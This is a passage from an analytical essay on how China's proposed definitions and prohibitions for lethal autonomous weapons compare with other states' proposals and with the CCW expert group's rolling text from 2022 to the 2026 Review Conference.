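This munition is lethal, but it can be stopped, attacks only certain targets and does not learn, so it is neither a LAWS under China's 2018 definition nor unacceptable under the 2022 one. It is acceptable if its recall function counts as human control and if the munition can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones well enough to comply with the law.

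Without the radio link, nobody could recall the munition after launch. It would no longer be "always under human control", and people could not suspend it at any time, so it would not be acceptable. But it would still choose its targets and would not learn, so it would not have all five characteristics and would not be unacceptable either.

| Test | Munition with recall | Munition without recall |
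|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Arguable | Yes, if the task begins at launch |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No |
| Evolution | No | No |
| Always under human control | Yes, while the radio works | No |
| China's category | Acceptable, if it can comply with humanitarian law | Neither |

China did not say what rule applies to a weapon that is neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable". The ban would not cover it, and the recommendations in paragraphs 14 and 15 are for acceptable systems. One could argue that the 2021 position paper rules out such a weapon entirely, because China wrote there that weapons must be under human control. But that reading would make China's prohibition far wider than its list of characteristics, and a government that wanted to field the munition would naturally rely on the list.

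The gap would matter in practice because recall depends on a radio link, which armies routinely jam. By jamming the link, an enemy could turn an acceptable munition into an uncategorised one in mid-flight. The designer might program the munition to crash or fly home when it loses contact, which would make it safer, but no person would be suspending it.

### "Not limited to" and "all of the five"

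Paragraph 11 offers one possible way to close the gap. In it, China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable systems should "include but not limited to" the five, which suggests that a weapon might be unacceptable for other reasons. Paragraph 12, however, refers to systems with "all of the five characteristics", which suggests a fixed threshold.

One way to reconcile them is to treat the five characteristics as the clearest case. States would first prohibit weapons with all five by treaty, and could later agree that other weapons are unacceptable too. But if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding a sixth makes the ban narrower. The words "not limited to" widen the ban only if some characteristics are enough on their own or in smaller combinations.

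Canada asked about the emphasis on lethality, which it feared could allow the production and use of non-lethal weapons. China replied on 25 July 2022 that states had to take the five features together and could not single out any one of them, so it saw no problem with including lethality (Acheson, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, 2022).

The reply does not answer Canada's point. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, an autonomous weapon built to injure without killing is not covered, even if it has the other four. The exchange did clarify China's reading, under which the munition that cannot be recalled falls outside the prohibited category.

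### What the ban would add

At the July session, Ireland complained that saying "Weapons that are illegal are illegal" would not satisfy the group's mandate or the public. Acheson (2022), in *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems*, reports that Stop Killer Robots agreed. Both were speaking about two-tier plans in general, but the objection is especially strong against China's plan, which would prohibit only indiscriminate weapons, whose use is already unlawful.

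Even where a rule already exists, a treaty can stop states from developing, producing or selling a weapon before it is used, and it can spare other governments from arguing case by case that the weapon is unlawful. China's ban would probably not spare them those arguments, because a critic would also have to prove that the weapon had the other four characteristics. The ban's value therefore depends largely on whether it covers development and production, which China left unclear when it stopped limiting the ban to use.

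Mako's objection concerns the weapons the ban does not cover. Humanitarian law relies on commanders answering for violations, and he argues that responsibility is considerably harder to assign when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous. If the recallable munition destroys an ambulance, the commander who launched it may say that it had passed its tests, the operator that there were only a few seconds to recall it, and the manufacturer that the army used it in terrain it was not designed for.

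The guiding principles rule out holding the machine responsible, but they do not settle which person is. China's 2021 paper called for an accountability mechanism. The 2022 working paper does not, even though its paragraph 13 would allow highly autonomous weapons into service.

Any plan that permits some autonomy has to deal with the problem Mako raises, so Mako's point is not an argument for widening China's ban in every respect. Partial autonomy also does not make responsibility impossible to assign. For example, a commander who sends a munition into a town knowing that it confuses ambulances with trucks is clearly responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone acted reasonably and the machine still failed, and for these cases China offered only training and national measures.

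### Legitimate defence and the European alternative

China argued for a narrow ban on the grounds that countries should "strike a balance between legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns". It said in paragraph 3 that military AI should reduce casualties among soldiers, protect civilians and prevent unintended escalation. A broad ban could prevent these benefits and deprive states of defences they consider necessary, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react. Principle (k) of 2019 also describes the CCW's aim as a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations, so China was appealing to an aim that every party had accepted.

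This is a good reason not to prohibit all autonomy, but it does not explain why states should prohibit only weapons with all five characteristics. A treaty could protect missile defences by exempting defensive systems or those that attack only equipment, and China had asked the GGE to make both distinctions. A long-range munition that nobody can recall is much harder to justify on these grounds.

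The joint *Working paper* (2022) by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden also proposed a two-tier approach and accepted the need for a balance. It would outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". This ban is also narrow, because almost any weapon that an officer launches is inside some chain of command. Article 36's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* (2021) had already criticised France and Germany for an approach that might amount to a "rhetorical rejection" of fully autonomous weapons. But the European ban applies whether or not the weapon is indiscriminate or able to learn, and it explicitly covers development, production, acquisition, deployment and use.

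Their second tier covers all other lethal weapons with autonomous features, so the munition without recall is not left outside both categories. Its users would have to understand how it behaves, limit where and for how long it operates, and make the critical decisions about force themselves. The states also wanted after-action reviews and investigations of credible reports of violations, which partly answer Mako's objection. They were more lenient than China on deactivation. People should be able to deactivate a weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible", whereas China's acceptable weapons must allow suspension at any time, without exception.

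The European states did not specify a legal form for their commitments. Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, published the following year, groups their paper with China's as proposals that support two tiers without expressly calling for a binding instrument. This slightly understates China's proposal, which does state, however tentatively, the goal of a "legal instrument" for the prohibited category. China was more willing than the Europeans to name a treaty as a goal, but less willing to say what states would have to do.

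By July most states could accept a two-tier approach as a way forward, and even the United States thought it might be compatible with its own proposal for voluntary good practices. Russia, Cuba and to some extent India objected to most of the chair's draft report. The GGE adopted the report only after cutting nearly all of the draft's substance, and agreed to "intensify" its consideration of the proposals in 2023.

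## The rolling text and the treaty question, 2023–2025

At their 2023 meeting, the CCW's parties asked the GGE to write "a set of elements of an instrument", according to the mandate reprinted in the United Nations record of the August 2024 session. The mandate did not specify what kind of instrument it would be. The elements are draft provisions that the parties could later put into a binding protocol, a political declaration or a code of practice. Russia and the United States could therefore help draft them without accepting that they were writing a treaty, and China could do so without saying whether it was time for one.

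The group had to report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in 2026 and preferably finish its work by the end of 2025. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a rolling text and revised it after hearing objections. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to diplomats in New York, he called the text his "best guess" and treated a binding instrument as beyond the group's mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists full versions from November 2024 and May 2025, with partial revisions in March and September.

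The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, has five parts, which delegates call boxes. They cover what counts as a LAWS, existing law, prohibitions and human control, precautions throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. The text opens with the usual proviso that no part has consensus until the whole text does, so a government that did not object to a sentence in December had not yet committed itself to it.

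China, under Ambassador Shen Jian, submitted no working paper to the GGE in 2025. Brazil, Czechia, India and the United States each submitted one, and eleven states including the United States proposed a set of draft articles. China did take part in the discussions, and spoke in New York on 12 May, for example, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It may also have commented on drafts in private. The ICRC complained in August 2024 that the chair had taken wording from closed consultations, so most delegations had not seen "how this sausage was made".

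### What counts as a LAWS

Delegates spent most of the August 2024 session on this question. Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, reports that China, Russia, Türkiye and the United States considered an agreed characterisation essential for moving forward. The chair produced four versions in a week, and most states present seemed to think each one weaker than the last. Panama protested that he had deleted references to "nominal human input" and "human intervention" that most delegations supported. Varella blames a small minority for this. She names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of central parts of the text, but does not name China.

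China supported keeping the word "lethal". Israel argued that including non-lethal force could draw the group into subjects outside the CCW's scope, such as law enforcement, and China and India made similar remarks. Austria replied that people would use these systems in all kinds of settings, and that this was one of the biggest problems with them.

China's concern about the CCW's remit is reasonable, since the Convention deals with armed conflict, but "lethal" is a poor word for keeping the police out of the discussion. Police weapons can kill, and an army can use an autonomous weapon that only injures. It would be simpler to limit the text to armed conflict directly. The December version comes close to this by confining the characterisation to the scope of the CCW, but that phrase is in square brackets, which normally mark wording that diplomats have not agreed.

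In March 2025 the delegations argued about what "lethal" meant. *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (Varella, 2025) reports that Russia said damage to objects fell outside the term, and that Singapore proposed limiting it to weapons designed to kill. Norway objected that the group would then be describing only anti-personnel weapons. The chair later removed the definition of "lethal", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. The word stayed in the text, as China wanted, but it now excludes very little. Under the December text, a weapon can be a LAWS even if it is used only to cause injury or destroy objects.

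The rolling text describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This is much closer to the ICRC's description than to China's 2018 definition, which required that nobody intervene during the entire task. The rolling text's description applies if nobody intervenes in identifying, selecting, and engaging the target, even if a person steers the weapon to the battlefield and sets the parameters of its targets in advance.

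Delegations also disagreed about the three functions. Some wanted a weapon to count only if it performed all three autonomously, while others, including Switzerland, were wary of a cumulative test. If an analyst identifies ten radar stations from satellite images and a drone then chooses which to destroy, one could argue that the drone selected and engaged its target but did not identify it. The chair put "identify" back into the December version and added the sentence about target parameters to address this concern. That sentence probably covers the drone if the analyst gave it a description of a radar station, but this is less clear if the analyst gave it ten sets of coordinates.

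China's five characteristics do not appear in the rolling text as a list, but the ideas behind them do:

| China's characteristic | Treatment in the December 2025 rolling text |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Part of the name, but weapons that only injure or damage objects can count |
| Autonomy | No human intervention in identifying, selecting and engaging a target |
| Impossibility of termination | States should ensure timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both |
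| Indiscriminate effect | Ban on using inherently indiscriminate LAWS |
| Evolution | States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention |

The drafters treated an inability to stop the weapon and a capacity to evolve as dangers that states should each prevent. China's list makes them two of five conditions, all of which a weapon must meet before the ban applies. China could accept the text's broad characterisation without contradicting its 2022 paper, which had already proposed that the GGE discuss a wider group of weapons than China wanted to prohibit. The text conflicts with China's position on which of those weapons to ban.

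### Which weapons and activities to prohibit

The December text prohibits the use of LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are "inherently indiscriminate" or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. This adds little to existing law, and it covers few weapons, because even a crude autonomous munition could lawfully attack a lone warship far out at sea. A more useful paragraph prohibits using LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This test depends on the situation as well as the weapon, so a munition that is lawful at sea could be unlawful in a town.

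A hypothetical self-learning robot that attacks only soldiers would fall outside China's proposed ban. Using it would probably still violate the rolling text, because its commander could hardly anticipate what it would do.

The text also restricts more than use. States "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law, apart from the minimum they need for training and countermeasures. In 2018 China wanted to ban only use, and in 2022 it left open whether to ban more than that. If it accepts the December wording, it will have changed its position on production, but not necessarily on development, which is not among the forbidden activities. States must take the prohibitions "into account" when they design and develop weapons, but that would still allow a good deal of research.

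In August 2024, resistance to this part of the text came mainly from Russia and the United States rather than China. Russia said it was premature to organise the text around prohibitions and regulations, and both countries proposed changes that Varella thought weakened the draft significantly. They also opposed a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". That sentence is not in the December version. China had itself proposed a structure of prohibitions and regulations in 2022, so it had less reason to object to the framework than to how many weapons the prohibitions would cover.

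### "Human control" and "meaningful human control"

The November 2024 version contained a stronger rule on human control than the December 2025 version. According to Digital Watch, it prohibited LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 version has no such prohibition, but states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and that states "should" achieve this by limiting a weapon's targets, area and time of operation, and the number of attacks it can make.

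The chair also moved the phrase from the box on existing law to the box on rules specific to LAWS. The move helps states that deny that humanitarian law already requires human control. It also leaves open the possibility of a future instrument creating that requirement.

In March 2025 most delegations wanted to keep this phrase or something like it, while others wanted to delete it. The United States argued that using a computer is the more ethical choice if its decision saves civilian lives. The discussion was one of the most detailed the group had held in years, but Varella does not report what China said.

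Commentators sometimes credit China with a stronger term. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, says China has consistently told the GGE that LAWS must stay under "Meaningful Human Control". He defines this as human oversight, judgement and accountability over critical functions, particularly choosing targets and deciding to attack. However, he quotes Chinese delegates only as saying "always under human control", a phrase from the 2022 paper.

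China's own papers support the weaker term. China rejected "meaningful human control" in 2016 and wrote only "human control" in 2021 and 2022. In 2022 it mainly asked that people be able to suspend a weapon, which they could do without having judged any of its targets. "Meaningful human control", as Mako defines it, is therefore a misleading name for China's standard.

China used neither term in October 2025, when it told the UN General Assembly that military AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". The speech was short and covered conventional weapons in general, which may explain the looser wording, so it is not good evidence that China had dropped its earlier demand.

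China's 2022 standard for stopping a weapon is stricter than the rolling text's. The vehicle-hunting munition without a radio link would not count as acceptable under China's standard, because nobody can suspend it in flight. Under the rolling text, a timer that destroys the munition after twenty minutes could be enough, since states may rely on self-destruction instead of deactivation. But the rolling text's other measures all apply to the munition, while under China's standard it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

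### "When the conditions are mature"

China's support for a treaty has always come with a demand for definitions. In 2016, it wanted states to agree on them before discussing anything else. In its 2022 working paper, China called the definition of LAWS "the key of negotiating any practical control measures". It has since made the condition more explicit. Mako quotes a 2024 statement in which China backed a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe".

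China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), made in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, contains almost the same condition. China supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". "Ripe" and "mature" are probably two translations of one Chinese phrase. It wanted states to reach "consensus" first on "working characterisations" of the weapons and on "the scope of the regulation". China sounded noticeably less eager than in April 2018, when it had expressed a desire to negotiate and conclude a protocol, with no such condition in the published quotation.

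China's wording sets a slightly lower bar than the 2016 paper. A working characterisation is provisional, so states can agree on one for negotiations and leave the final definition for later. "Scope of the regulation" is less clear. It could mean the weapons that a treaty covers, the activities it forbids, or whether it applies outside armed conflict. China did not say which of these questions states had to settle first, or how many states had to agree.

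Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties to the Convention and three observer states that declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text, as Reaching Critical Will also reports in *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). France, Germany and Pakistan joined the statement, but China did not. China had a point about the definition, which Liu still counted among the main disagreements after that session (*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

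The problem with China's condition is that other states can prevent it from being met. If "consensus" has its usual CCW meaning, Russia or the United States can do so by objecting to a characterisation, and China would then never have to oppose a treaty itself. States also tend to settle definitions and scope during negotiations. China itself argued over the scope of the laser protocol while negotiating it in 1995.

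China could answer that negotiating early, while states still disagree about the subject, would waste time. It could also repeat its 2017 argument that a treaty without the main military powers would be pointless. This is a serious argument, particularly for a country that worries about American weapons. But if China's real condition is that the United States and Russia take part, agreement on a characterisation will not meet it.

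The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and the diplomat presiding over preparations for the Review Conference said that the group had agreed on a set of elements. China could have blocked the report but did not. If China was waiting for agreed elements, it had much less reason to wait after that date, although critics considered the report heavily watered down.

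### The General Assembly and the CCW

Supporters of a treaty have also turned to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. On 6 November 2025 its disarmament committee voted on a draft resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument. Mako reports that 156 states voted for it, that Russia and the United States voted against, and that China abstained.

The abstention came within weeks of China's statement that it supported a binding instrument under the right conditions. The two are compatible, and the vote is better evidence of a lack of urgency than of opposition to a treaty. China has said repeatedly that the CCW is the best place for this work, and it may not have wanted to strengthen a rival forum. Still, the resolution built on the GGE's work and could not bind anyone, so China would have risked little by voting for it. By abstaining, it avoided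 both joining the opponents and adding to the pressure for a deadline.

China again made clear its preference for the CCW in its *Working paper* of November 2025, written for the annual meeting of the Convention's parties. China described the Convention as "the most appropriate forum for discussions on LAWS" and called for the GGE to make substantive progress "as soon as possible". The paper did not mention a treaty on LAWS, the five characteristics or the categories of 2022. It listed China's position papers on military AI and on AI ethics as examples of the country's contributions to the GGE, but not its 2018 or 2022 paper on LAWS.

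This omission probably does not mean that China was quietly abandoning the five characteristics. The paper is a general statement about the Convention, with more on clearing landmines than on autonomous weapons, and China had mentioned a binding instrument only a month earlier. Mako writes that China's cumulative test for prohibited weapons remained unchanged through the 2025 sessions. The paper is dated 27 November and was also unlikely to influence any decision that month. Varella (2025) explains in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that the parties had cut their three-day meeting to a single day, 12 November, for administrative and procedural business.

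### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties took up the treaty question at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, without deciding whether it would be binding.

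Before the conference began, the Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) named those two countries as the likely opponents. Neither Løvold nor ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names China among the states that weakened the mandate. That fits China's stated support for a treaty but is weak evidence of how hard China pushed for one, since Russia's objection alone was enough to stop the negotiation. The outcome keeps the work inside the CCW and under the consensus rule, as China had asked.
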